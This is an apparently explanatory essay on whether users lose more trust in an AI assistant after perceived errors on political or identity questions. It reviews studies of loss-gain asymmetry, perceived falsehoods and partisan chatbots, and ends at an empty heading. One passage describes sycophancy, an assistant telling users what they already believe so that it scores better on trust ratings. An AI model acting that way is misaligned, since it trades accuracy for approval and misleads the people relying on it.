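# How much trust an AI loses when people think it is wrong on political and identity questions

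## What the claim says and how to break it into testable parts

People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT about things they cannot easily check, so an assistant is useful only as far as they trust its answers. Mistakes reduce that trust. According to one claim, users lose far more trust after a single statement they believe is false on a political or identity question than after an ordinary mistake. This claim matters most to anyone offering an honest AI system to people who doubt the system or its maker before they have used it.

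Suppose an assistant makes two errors with the same user. She first asks when a film came out, and the assistant says 1994 when the correct year is 1995. Later she asks about a close local election that her party lost and still disputes. The assistant says officials rejected 1,200 postal ballots, when they rejected 2,100. She knows the right figure both times, and each error is one wrong number in an otherwise sound answer.

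If the claim is right, Monday's error does little to reduce the user's trust in the assistant. She may look up the next release date herself, but she goes on using the assistant much as before. After Tuesday, she stops trusting its answers about elections and starts to wonder who built it and what they want her to think. She is also less willing to accept its answers about tax or vaccines, and a quick correction does not restore her trust.

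The film date is a routine error, meaning a mistake on a matter in which the person has no group loyalty or personal stake. The question about the ballots is identity-laden, meaning that its answer bears on a group or trait the person considers part of who they are, such as party, religion, race or gender.

### Trust, reliance and the grounds for trusting

Trust is a person's willingness to accept a source's word when they cannot check it. This narrows the workplace definition in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Researchers usually measure trust with survey ratings.

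Reliance is what the person does with the answers, whether or not they say they trust them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, treats trust as a subjective attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. Someone may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, as the students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) did. One complained that AI is "terrible at math", and another explained that at two in the morning it was the only option.

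People's ratings of an AI and how often they follow its advice tend to move together, but only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between the two, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. That figure is shaky, because the same study reports negative correlations within its separate explanation conditions. A drop in ratings after a political error is therefore weak evidence that anyone stopped using the assistant. People who keep using it may still have minded the error.

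Mayer and colleagues reviewed the earlier literature and identified three grounds for trusting a source: ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the truster) and integrity. These are perceptions of the source, so Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade (2025), in *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, distinguish trustworthiness, which describes the source, from trust, which describes the person judging it. Serious doubt about any one of the three grounds can be enough to undermine trust.

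Ability is specific to a domain. A manager may trust an analyst with figures but not with an important customer. A wrong film date is therefore evidence about the assistant's knowledge of film dates, and perhaps of trivia generally, but it need not be strong evidence about its ability in other domains.

Mayer and colleagues define integrity as the truster's perception that the source keeps to a set of principles the truster finds acceptable. In their example, a source committed to profit at any cost has no integrity in the eyes of someone who rejects that principle, however consistently the source behaves. Similarly, an assistant that holds both political parties to one standard of evidence can seem to lack integrity to a user who thinks the standard belongs to the other side. Mayer and colleagues also proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before the truster has seen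 much evidence of goodwill or the lack of it. A distrustful audience trying a new assistant is at that stage.

### True statements that people take for false

In the example, the assistant was wrong about the ballots. If it had instead given the correct figure, 2,100, but the user had read 4,000 on a site she trusts, she would still think it was wrong about the election. People lose trust in the assistant over a perceived falsehood, which is a statement they believe is false, whether or not it is. Since a statement can be true or false, and a person can believe it is true or false, there are four cases.

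| | The user believes it | The user disbelieves it |
|---|---|---|
| **The statement is true** | Trust holds or grows | An honest AI loses trust |
| **The statement is false** | Trust holds until the user finds out | A mistaken AI loses trust |

Good experimental evidence supports the bottom row. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions on science, logic and probability, discuss five of them with an adviser, and then answer again. The researchers instructed the AI advisers to argue for answers that were always right, always wrong or, in some of the experiments, right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to side with the reliable assistant 67% of the time and with the unreliable one 21% of the time. When they weren't told the correct answers,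 the always-wrong assistant persuaded them more often than the always-right one, 48% of the time against 38%.

Jones and colleagues point out that users may never get such feedback on historical or political matters, because no event decisively settles them. The user still judges the assistant's answers, but against what she already believes, so a true answer can end up in the top right of the table.

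Many people disbelieve true statements, especially politically unwelcome ones. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. Participants were better at rejecting false items than at accepting true ones, by a small margin of 0.32 standard deviations. They showed no clear lean towards belief or disbelief when the news suited their politics, but the lean towards disbelief was 0.78 standard deviations stronger, a large difference, when the news went against their politics. They told true from false about equally well in both cases, but rated unwelcome items as less accurate whether or not they were true. Many people distrust the news media itself, so the size of the effect could well differ for an AI's answers.

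An accurate answer about an election can seem wrong to many users at once. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 63% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats believed Donald Trump's false claim that the 2020 election was stolen, according to The Star's *Trump's election fraud claims spread distrust before midterms, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* (2026). In June, YouGov's *Half of Republicans say 2020 presidential election was rigged* (2026) reported a lower figure for Republicans. By either poll, an assistant that answers accurately will seem wrong to at least half of Republicans.

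The group also changes with events. NPR's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (2026) describes polling in which 52% of Republicans trusted that officials had counted the votes accurately after their party lost the 2026 midterms. After Trump won in 2024, more than 80% had confidence in the count. If an assistant said that both counts were accurate, with equally good evidence for each, far more Republicans might disbelieve it about 2026.

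These polls bear on how often an honest AI will seem wrong, and the claim is about something else, namely how much each such occasion costs. Roughly,

total trust lost = number of perceived falsehoods × average loss from each.

An assistant could lose a lot of trust among Republicans over elections even if each answer they disbelieved reduced their trust no more than a wrong film date would, because they might disbelieve many answers. Anyone who sees trust fall after a run of political questions has to separate the number of answers people disbelieved from the trust lost over each one before concluding that a perceived error reduces trust more when it is about politics.

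An AI system can easily avoid the top right of the table by telling users what they already believe. This is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It replaces a true statement that loses trust now with a false one that loses none until someone checks it, which may never happen on political questions. A sycophantic assistant would therefore look like the better product if it were judged on trust ratings alone.

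### Slovic's nuclear plant

The idea that trust falls faster than it rises is much older than AI assistants. Its best-known form comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), which tried to explain why disputes over technological hazards had become so bitter. Slovic argued that these conflicts were a side effect of participatory democracy, amplified by technological and social changes that systematically destroy trust, rather than a result of public ignorance or irrationality.

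Slovic's evidence included a survey about a fictitious nuclear power plant, described in the archived record of the data, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998). For each of 45 hypothetical news events, respondents indicated whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management and thought about how large the effect would be. They rated each event separately, as though it were the only one.

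Bad news had a much greater effect than good news, according to the summary in *Vulnerability or resilience?* (Zhu, Yao and Jiang, 2023). Slovic also drew on work by the psychologists Rothbart and Park on how people judge character. Favourable traits take many acts to establish and are easy to lose, while unfavourable traits are easy to acquire and hard to lose. From this he derived the asymmetry principle, which holds that trust is easier to destroy than to create because negative events weigh more than positive ones. Applied to single events, the principle becomes the loss-gain asymmetry, in which one bad event lowers trust more than a comparable good event raises it.

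It is hard to decide which good and bad events are "comparable", such as which good event equals a radiation leak. A nuclear plant that runs safely for a year makes very little news. A researcher who compares dramatic bad events with dull good ones will find that the bad ones affect trust more, even if people weigh comparable events equally. An AI assistant's right and wrong answers are easier to match because both can concern the same sort of question.

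Slovic's respondents were also predicting their own reactions to imagined news, one item at a time. Their ratings don't show how someone would react to a first bad answer from a source that had already given them two hundred good ones. The survey supports part of the claim about AI, but it measured trust, not reliance, and did not compare a political error with a neutral one.

Maliqi and colleagues compare the asymmetry principle, in which bad news affects trust more than good news does, with a rival account called belief-congruent bias, in which people give more weight to information that fits what they already think. Both accounts predict that an error will weigh more with a distrustful audience, because it is both bad news and expected news. For people who already like the assistant, the asymmetry principle still predicts that the error will weigh more, but belief-congruent bias predicts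 that they will discount it. Researchers therefore cannot tell which is at work if they recruit only sceptics.

### Four statements that can fail separately

The claim with which the example began runs several predictions together. Taken apart, they are:

1. An error costs more trust than a correct answer earns.
2. The loss is larger when the error falls on an identity-laden question.
3. The loss spreads beyond the subject of the error.
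4. The lost trust is harder to win back than trust lost through a routine error.

Any of these could be false with the others true, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The idea that errors lower trust more than correct answers raise it has been tested the longest, with mixed results. Zhu and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that it holds only under some conditions. If it were false, an assistant could make up for each mistake with about one correct answer, even on politics.

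Testing whether an identity-laden subject enlarges the loss of trust means comparing two errors that differ only in subject, like the film date and the ballots. Politics might also enlarge gains, so that a user who expected bias and got a fair answer would raise her opinion of the assistant more than she would over any correct film date. Political questions would then affect trust more than other questions without lowering it overall.

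The direct evidence from AI errors is thin and mixed. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) sorted users' comments on chatbot errors that came with an apology. About 19% treated a biased answer as a major error and 40% treated it as minor, each about twice the share for a plain factual mistake. This looks more like users disagreeing about how serious a biased answer is than like all of them judging it more harshly. The biased answers also may not have involved the user's own identity.

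Spillover is the spread of lost trust from one answer to other topics, other AI systems or the organisation behind them. Without it, the user in the example would stop asking about elections but keep asking about films and tax, which many operators could accept. Some evidence suggests that spillover happens but is weaker than the original loss of trust. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), the stronger of two treatments lowered people's ratings of how persuasive a chatbot had been by 0.31 standard deviations. It lowered their willingness to let an AI challenge their political and economic opinions in future by 0.20, and their general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.10.

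A large loss of trust that a correction repairs within a week is a much smaller problem than a small loss that lasts. Much of the relevant research concerns how people forgive other people. Maliqi and colleagues describe experiments with job candidates in which an apology restored more trust than a denial when observers attributed the violation to a lack of knowledge or skill (a competence violation). Denial worked better when observers attributed it to dishonesty or bias (an integrity violation). Trust lost over a political answer might therefore need a different remedy without being harder to restore.

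When an AI is wrong, the user may not know which kind of breach has occurred. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked people who had talked with the always-wrong assistant why it had been wrong. Participants rated honest error and an instruction to mislead almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale, although the researchers had instructed the assistant to mislead them.

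## Checking whether one error costs more trust than one correct answer earns

The clearest test of whether an error lowers trust more than a correct answer raises it used news stories rather than AI answers. In *Why do so few people share fake news?*, Altay, Hacquin and Mercier (2020) reported four experiments with 3,656 people in the United States. They registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance. Two of the experiments measured trust.

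In the first experiment, 1,040 people read politically neutral stories from an invented news outlet or an invented acquaintance on Facebook. Each person read three real stories, three fake stories, three real stories followed by a fake one, or three fake stories followed by a real one. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how reliable the source was and how likely they would be to return to it, and the researchers combined the two ratings into a measure of trust. Participants learned which stories were fake only after giving their ratings, so the ratings reflect how plausible the stories seemed.

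### The loss-gain ratio

Dividing the trust lost over one error by the trust gained over one correct item gives a loss-gain ratio. For the neutral stories:

loss = trust after three real stories − trust after three real and one fake = 0.98 points

gain = trust after three fake stories and one real − trust after three fake = 0.30 points

loss-gain ratio = 0.98 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 3.3

One fake story lowered trust in the source about as much as three real ones would have raised it at that rate. If trust were proportional to the share of real stories, one fake story would lower it only as much as one real story raised it, because the extra story changes that share by the same amount, from 100% to 75% or from 0% to 25%.

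The second experiment repeated the test on 1,532 people, using political stories. Each participant saw stories that all favoured their own party or all favoured the other party.

| Stories | Trust lost over one fake story | Trust gained over one real story | Loss-gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.98 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Favouring the reader's party | 0.95 | 0.48 | 2.0 |
| Favouring the other party | 0.99 | 0.06 | 16.5 |

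A source whose fake story suited readers' politics lost about as much trust as a neutral source did. The ratio differs between the rows because the gains in trust differ. A source whose stories favoured the other party gained almost no trust from a real story.

The ratios are imprecise because the gains in trust are small, so a small error in estimating a gain changes the ratio a great deal. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 15 for neutral stories and 1.1 to 5.2 for congenial ones. For stories that favoured the other party, the data are consistent with any ratio of about 3 or more, and the gain may have been zero.

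A ratio also implies how many errors a source can afford. Trust holds steady when

share of errors × loss = share of correct items × gain,

which makes the affordable share of errors 1 ÷ (1 + ratio). That comes to about 23% for neutral stories, 33% for congenial ones and 6% for stories that favour the other party. If readers of both parties thought that one story in ten was false, the source would gain trust among readers whose side it favoured and lose it among the rest. This assumes that each story moves trust by a fixed amount whatever came before it, which is unlikely to hold over months of use, so the percentages are only illustrations.

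Part of the neutral ratio may come from the choice of stories. In a pretest, people rated the fake stories 2.35 for accuracy on average and the real ones 4.16, and Altay and colleagues describe the real ones as at least somewhat plausible. An outlandish story is stronger evidence against a source than a somewhat plausible one is in its favor. The ratio also doesn't measure what it takes to regain lost trust, since nobody in the experiments saw a source share a fake story and then return to real ones.

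### Audiences for whom good news weighs more

Belief-congruent bias, the tendency to interpret news in line with what one already believes, may explain some of this asymmetry. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and found that bad news affected trust more than good news did, as Slovic had found for nuclear power. But British opinion leaned against genetically modified food, so the bad news also fitted what many respondents already thought. Respondents with clear views interpreted events in line with those views. Only respondents with intermediate views gave bad news more weight in a way that their prior attitudes could not easily explain.

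Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, tested the same idea in a second industry. They first reanalysed Slovic's nuclear data and found that bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average while good news raised it by 3.07, a ratio of 1.5. They then told participants that twelve events had happened in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news again weighed more than good news for nuclear power, but good news weighed more for pharmaceuticals.

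Even a disaster may not overturn a settled view. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed the same people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident and again afterwards. Opposition grew only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

How much more bad news affects trust than good news also depends on whether the news is about a single event or a general policy. When Eiser and White sorted Slovic's items into these two groups, bad events moved trust about twice as much as good events (5.10 points against 2.50), while bad policies moved it only slightly more than good ones (4.35 against 3.64). In a follow-up experiment, good and bad policies had equal effects. An AI's answer is a single event, but a published accuracy record is closer to a policy and might earn more trust than any one correct answer.

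Another explanation starts from what people expect of a source's accuracy. In an experiment by Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, 89 people estimated how much of a display was blue and how much was orange, saw a computer's recommendation, and then revised their estimate. The researchers measured reliance as a weight:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (recommendation − first estimate)

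Someone who first says 50%, sees a recommendation of 60% and settles on 55% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Most participants roughly took a weighted average of the two numbers, with a fairly steady weight. They did not consistently give less weight to recommendations that were far from their own estimate.

The recommendations were accurate at first, then much less accurate, then accurate again, and participants saw the true answer after every trial. The average weight participants gave the recommendations fell from 0.57 to 0.32, then rose to only 0.46, so they regained a little over half of the reliance they had lost. Their own first estimates had improved by then, which gave them some reason to rely on the computer less. But their revised estimates were worse than at the start, so they were now relying on it too little.

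Love and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this happens because people who trust a source expect different answers from it than people who distrust it. Someone who trusts the source expects its answers to be close to the truth, so a single answer that is far off contradicts that expectation. Someone who distrusts it expects its answers to vary widely and sometimes be right, so one good answer is consistent with what they already expect. Trust would then fall faster than it rises even if people had no special sensitivity to bad news.

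The two explanations make different predictions about distrustful users. Under belief-congruent bias, an error should greatly reduce their trust, but if the loss depends on surprise, it should be small because these users expected the error. The news experiments fit neither explanation well. A source whose stories favoured the other party gained almost no trust from a real story, as both explanations would predict, but it lost as much trust over a fake story as every other source did.

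### What people do after an AI is wrong

People may not react to a machine's failure as they do to a person's. Zhu and colleagues had 138 students play a two-round game in which they could take a safe sum or risk it for a larger one. When the students believed that a partner had decided the outcome, a bad result lowered their willingness to take the risk again by 1.32 points on a nine-point scale, and a good result raised it by 0.40. The drop was 3.3 times the rise, though the difference was only borderline significant. When they believed that a random draw had decided the outcome, bad results did not have a larger effect than good ones.

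Texas McCombs' *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust* describes related games in which people's trust did not fall even after an algorithm kept all their money. One of the researchers explained that people do not see dealings with AI as social. A chat assistant may well feel more social than an algorithm in a money game.

Love and colleagues cite two other experiments on trust in machines. In one, an automated aid's failures lowered trust more than its successes raised it. In the other, people lost more trust in an algorithm than in a human who made the same mistake.

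The conversations that Jones and colleagues studied come closest to ordinary use of an assistant. Participants had already answered the final question correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Four earlier successes were enough for the reliable assistant to persuade 67% of participants to give up their correct answer.

In another of their experiments the assistant had been right about either all four earlier questions or half of them, and participants had seen the correct answers. On the fifth question people sided with the always-right assistant 90% of the time and the half-right one 55%. The best comparison for the starting level, before the assistant had any record, is 74%. These figures allow a rough loss-gain ratio for reliance:

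1. Four correct answers raised reliance from 74% to 90%, or about 4 points each.
2. Two correct answers and two errors lowered it from 74% to 55%, a fall of 19 points.
3. If the two correct answers added 8 points, the two errors took away 27, or 13.5 each.
4. The ratio is 13.5 ÷ 4, or about 3.4.

The ratio's closeness to the neutral news ratio is probably a coincidence. Reliance started at 74%, so it had more room to fall than to rise, which would produce a ratio above 1 even if people weighed errors and correct answers equally. In the comparison the researchers planned in advance, reliance on the always-right assistant did not rise significantly. Jones and colleagues conclude that people begin by relying heavily on AI and lose that reliance when they see errors. They did not select participants for distrust, so the ratio may not apply to people who start with little trust, who have more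 of it to gain than to lose.

Stated trust and reliance can also recover at different rates. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, asked 131 people to sort images with advice from what they believed was an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first. Its accuracy then fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45% before returning to 90%. When accuracy recovered, people's performance returned to its earlier level, and so did their reports of how much they used the advice. Their stated trust, which had dropped while the advice was less accurate, stayed low.

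This result needs repeating because performance is an indirect sign of reliance and a single question measured trust. It also fits poorly with the colour experiment, where reliance itself recovered only in part. The colour task let people shift their estimate by any amount, which can reveal a small loss of reliance that a choice between two categories would hide. Given either result, an operator who sees usage return to normal after a bad week cannot conclude that trust has also returned.

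Half of the participants in the image task had also received a warning to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The warning did not improve their performance. They benefited slightly less from correct advice than participants who received no warning, and they were hardly any better at resisting wrong advice.

Errors also differ greatly in how much trust they lose, which an average loss per error doesn't show. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people review 14 images with an AI that made one mistake or none. The mistake was always to flag a harmless image as dangerous. It was either serious or mild, and came first, last or at a random point. Participants played a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children on social media, and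 rated their trust from 1 to 5 at the end.

Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious mistake came last. In the military setting, such a mistake left trust 0.85 points lower than when there was no mistake. A mild mistake in the same position barely changed trust. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." In the social media setting, the differences were smaller and could have been due to chance.

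Some people whose AI got the first image wrong said they warmed to it as it got the others right. People who saw a late mistake had no time for that and rated the AI soon afterwards, so part of the penalty might have faded within days. The same caution applies to the news experiments, in which the story that differed from the rest always came last.

### Errors people notice and errors they think they notice

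An error lowers trust only if the user notices it. In the colour experiment, the first bad recommendation came after a long run of good ones, and participants had to respond before seeing the true answer. They gave it an average weight of 0.50, compared with 0.59 on the previous trial. Over the whole bad phase, as they kept learning how wrong the advice had been, the weight averaged 0.32. In the image task, stated trust did not change measurably when accuracy first dropped from 90% to 75%, and fell only when errors became more frequent.

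Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in a conversational experiment, also without feedback. People sided with the always-right assistant 90% of the time, the half-right one 88% and the always-wrong one 89%. Four errors in a row had not made people less likely to side with the assistant. Likewise, a user who cannot tell that an answer is right has little reason to trust the assistant more for it.

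Jones and colleagues cite earlier work by Pescetelli and Yeung, in which people without feedback came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. Judging by agreement helps people find good advisers only as far as their own beliefs are right. The AI experiments removed this cue by having every assistant agree with the participant on two of the four early questions and contradict them on the other two. The always-right assistant contradicted false beliefs, and the always-wrong one contradicted true beliefs. Without feedback, participants went on to rely on both equally, as one would expect if they were judging by agreement alone.

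However, people can be persuaded to give up even firm beliefs. Pooling their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that an AI arguing for the right answer would persuade 77% of people who had been 90% confident in a wrong one. On science and logic questions, an assistant can show its working and a user can follow it, but it can't settle whether an election was fair or when life begins that way. A user who is contradicted on a political or moral question therefore seems more likely to decide that the assistant is wrong, though these experiments did not include such questions.

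If that is right, an assistant's actual error rate is a poor predictor of how much trust it will lose. Suppose it answers 100 questions about films and 100 about elections, with three errors in each set, and the user notices one error in each. She has no firm views about release dates, but ten of the accurate answers about elections contradict something she is sure of. She will count one error about films and eleven about elections. An operator who checks the answers only against the facts will miss ten of the eleven election errors she perceives.

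## Checking whether a political subject makes the loss larger

The second part of the claim is that an error costs more trust when it falls on an identity-laden question. For politics, that extra cost is:

extra loss from politics = trust lost over a political error − trust lost over a neutral error

The news experiments by Altay and colleagues come close to this comparison, and they suggest that a political subject makes little or no difference to the loss. One fake story lowered trust in its source by about one point, whether the stories were neutral or political. But Altay and colleagues tested neutral and political stories in separate experiments with different participants, and people may not judge a chatbot as they judge a news outlet.

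Other researchers have measured how trust changes when a source disagrees with participants, is given a political party, or comes with a warning that it is biased. In ordinary use, these tend to occur together. When the user in the ballot example reads the wrong figure, she finds an error, but the answer also contradicts her. She may think the assistant supports the other party, and she may have heard a politician call it biased. A study that varies only one of these factors cannot show how much trust was lost because of the error itself.

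### Human sources that take a side

The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden before the 2020 US presidential election. *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise* (Zhang, 2023) describes an experiment from the summer of 2021 in which 4,260 American adults read one of two short messages about the journal. One message reported the endorsement and the editors' reasons for it, and the other described *Nature*'s new visual design.

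Among Trump supporters, the endorsement message lowered ratings of how well informed *Nature* was by 0.845 standard deviations and ratings of how unbiased it was by 0.633. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the first drop would move someone from the middle of the sample to about the bottom fifth. Biden supporters' ratings rose by 0.108 and 0.045, and the second gain could be due to chance. On the first measure, Trump supporters' loss was nearly eight times Biden supporters' gain, so an audience split evenly between them would have trusted *Nature* less on average.

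Ratings of knowledge fell more than ratings of fairness, which is a little surprising because an endorsement reveals little about whether a journal's editors know their science. Trump supporters seem to have treated a political act as evidence about the editors' ability as well as their integrity.

While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang also offered participants articles from several sources about how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. Among Trump supporters, 37.1% of those who had read about the redesign asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 22.9% of those who had read about the endorsement, a 38% drop on a question that could affect their own health. Their trust in US scientists in general also fell, but by much less.

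The endorsement had a larger effect on people who had not expected *Nature* to make one. This fits Love and colleagues' suggestion that trust falls when a source does something its audience did not expect. People who already assume a source is partisan may lose less trust when it takes a side, because they already trust it less.

Zhang's experiment varied whether participants read about partisanship by *Nature*. The journal had got no fact wrong, and no participants read about a scientific mistake it had made, such as publishing a flawed paper that it had to retract. The experiment therefore shows that a source can lose a great deal of trust by taking a side, but it cannot show that a source loses more trust for a political error than for any other error.

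In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for Zhang's paper, one reviewer objected that the draft overstated its conclusion, because the experiment had shown that an endorsement can reduce trust, but not that *Nature*'s endorsement did so in 2020 or that others would in future. Zhang softened the claim and added that a single session could not show how long the effects last. Zhang also conceded that an endorsement by a less famous journal might not reduce trust in scientists more widely.

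The same reviewer pointed to an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues (2017), in which scientists who made public statements of advocacy lost little or no credibility. Zhang replied that supporting a climate policy is a milder form of advocacy than telling people how to vote. Giving a factual answer about a disputed election is milder than either, so 0.845 standard deviations is probably far too high an estimate of the trust an assistant would lose from one unwelcome answer.

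Disagreement alone can still cause a large loss of trust on a moral subject. Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026), in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*, had 1,776 people read about a researcher who had written a best-selling book on abortion. The researcher had either a medical degree and long experience studying the subject, or a mechanical engineering degree and less experience. Only some participants learned whether the researcher was pro-life or pro-choice.

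Whether the researcher shared the participant's view accounted for about 20% of the variation in trust, and expertise for about 7.5%. The average ratings show what this means in practice:

- Well-qualified, views unknown: 4.92
- Well-qualified, opposing view: 4.01
- Less qualified, views unknown: 3.98
- Less qualified, same view: 5.05

An opposing view lowered trust in the well-qualified researcher by 0.91 points, about the same as the 0.94-point gap between the two researchers when participants did not know their views. A shared view raised trust in the less-qualified researcher by 1.07 points, so on this subject agreement raised trust at least as much as disagreement lowered it. *Nature*'s endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in the journal much more than it raised Biden supporters' trust, perhaps because Biden supporters already trusted it more and their trust had less room to rise.

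Pro-life and pro-choice participants favoured researchers on their own side to about the same degree. People with stronger moral convictions about abortion, or more confidence in their beliefs, showed a stronger preference for researchers who agreed with them, but still gave credit for qualifications. Participants also thought that researchers who shared their view had studied the subject for longer and had a more relevant degree, although these effects were much smaller than the one on trust.

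In another experiment by Güngör and colleagues, 498 people judged experts on abortion, homelessness, police brutality, nutrition, skincare and stock investments without knowing the experts' opinions. A relevant degree, long experience and recognition from other scientists raised trust more than any other cues on both political and non-political topics. A political subject alone did not stop people from caring about expertise, but once people knew an expert's opinions, those opinions affected trust more than credentials did.

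Few people seem to realise how much politics affects their trust. Güngör and colleagues asked a separate group of 208 people what they look for in an expert, and the respondents did not rate political preferences as highly relevant. An operator who asks users whether politics affects their trust in an assistant may get a similarly misleading answer.

Güngör and colleagues varied disagreement and expertise in a study about abortion. Participants may well have considered the opposing view false, so the design comes close to testing a perceived falsehood. However, the study included no neutral topic for comparison. People may also lose trust in a skincare expert who contradicts them, and without knowing how much, we cannot tell what the subject of abortion added to the loss of trust from disagreement.

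### Chatbots that seem to be on the other side

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison tested whether people resist a chatbot more once they see it as an incongruent source, meaning one they believe is on the other political side. They recruited 2,144 Americans who each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant had a three-round conversation in which ChatGPT tried to change their mind without making up evidence.

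Beforehand, some participants read a general caution that AI systems can be biased and are not a final authority on contested issues. Others read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. A third group read this too, along with facts tying Sam Altman, who runs the company behind ChatGPT, to that party. They also saw a photograph of him with one of its leading politicians. The rest read nothing about bias.

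Agreement with the mistaken belief, measured on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points among people who had read nothing and by 0.86 points among those who had read the strongest warning. The second drop was 28% smaller, with a 95% interval from 16% to 40%. The warning without Altman was almost as effective, with a drop of 0.93 points. About 34% of people who had read nothing gave up the belief completely, compared with 22% of those who had read the strongest warning.

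People resisted ChatGPT more when they read that its bias favoured the other party, but a general caution that AI can be biased made no measurable difference. ChatGPT contradicted something the participant believed in every group, so contradiction alone cannot explain the extra resistance.

General trust fell much less, by 0.10 standard deviations. This may be because the question covered many systems and subjects, asking how far people trusted AI chatbots to give reliable information on topics they cared about. Someone can doubt ChatGPT on tax policy without doubting chatbots on everything else. ChatGPT also remained fairly persuasive with a warning, as the change of 0.86 points was 72% of the change without one.

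The transcripts suggest that people who had read the strongest warning wrote and argued more, but showed little sign of dismissing what ChatGPT told them. DiGiuseppe and Robison also found no evidence that the warnings worked better on strong partisans, people who disliked the other party more, or people who already distrusted AI. If that holds elsewhere, an accusation of bias is a problem with every audience, including people who began with a good opinion of the assistant.

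In this experiment, the researchers varied a warning but did not plant any errors, and all six topics were questions of economic policy. The results therefore cannot show whether an error on one of these topics would reduce trust more than an error on a neutral one.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, varied a chatbot's disagreement and its partisanship separately. Their 1,983 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, chose a political issue that mattered to them and described their position. The chatbot then told each participant that it was speaking from the viewpoint of many Democrats or many Republicans, and that it agreed or disagreed with their position. After a short, civil exchange, participants rated their trust in AI and their satisfaction with the discussion.

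The table shows how far each group's ratings differed from those of people whose chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them.

| Chatbot's party | Chatbot's opinion | Trust in AI | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own | Disagreed | −0.50 | −0.80 |
| The other party | Agreed | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| The other party | Disagreed | −0.26 | −0.71 |

If disagreement and partisanship each simply lowered trust, a chatbot from the other party that also disagreed would have come out worst. It lost the least. Averaging over all four groups separates the effects. Disagreement lowered trust by 0.15 points and membership of the other party lowered it by 0.10. A mismatch between the chatbot's party and its opinion had a larger effect than either:

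loss from mismatch = (0.495 + 0.447) ÷ 2 − (0 + 0.255) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.34 points

Participants lost the most trust when the chatbot did not act as they expected a member of its party to, which again suggests that surprise matters. Satisfaction, by contrast, depended mainly on whether the chatbot agreed with them. So someone who complains about an assistant's political answers may dislike them without having lost much trust in the assistant.

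The mismatch may also have looked like a factual error. Participants rated chatbots that defied expectations as poor representatives of their party. A Democrat whose chatbot opens by saying that many Democrats disagree with her may conclude that the AI is wrong about Democrats. Before the conversation, Kim and colleagues had measured trust in AI by asking whether people trusted it to give a fair and accurate account of what someone thinks. Participants who still had that question in mind would have had good reason to lower their trust ratings.

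How large these losses are depends on the rating scale. The trust ratings cannot have been yes/no answers, because yes/no answers from groups of about 500 could not produce standard errors as large as 0.043 to 0.047. These standard errors imply that individual ratings varied by about 0.7 points around the model's predictions. If so, the largest loss was about two-thirds of a standard deviation and the smallest about a third. Both are well above the 0.10 that followed DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning, although the questions may not have been comparable.

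Trust was an exploratory outcome that Kim and colleagues had not registered in advance, so the pattern needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Many participants also misread the chatbot, probably because it was so polite. Only 54% of those whose own-party chatbot disagreed with them said afterwards that it had mostly disagreed. The researchers contacted participants again at least a month later, but asked about their political attitudes, not their trust in AI.

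The subject did seem to matter for one of those attitudes, how far apart participants thought the two parties stood. Their estimates fell by 7.1 points out of 100 when an own-party chatbot disagreed about an issue other than the economy, but by only 0.9 points, which could be due to chance, when it disagreed about the economy. Kim and colleagues suggest that disagreement within a party is more surprising on morally charged issues. But participants chose their own issues, so those who picked the economy may have differed in other ways from those who picked abortion or immigration.

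### People who follow the other side's chatbot

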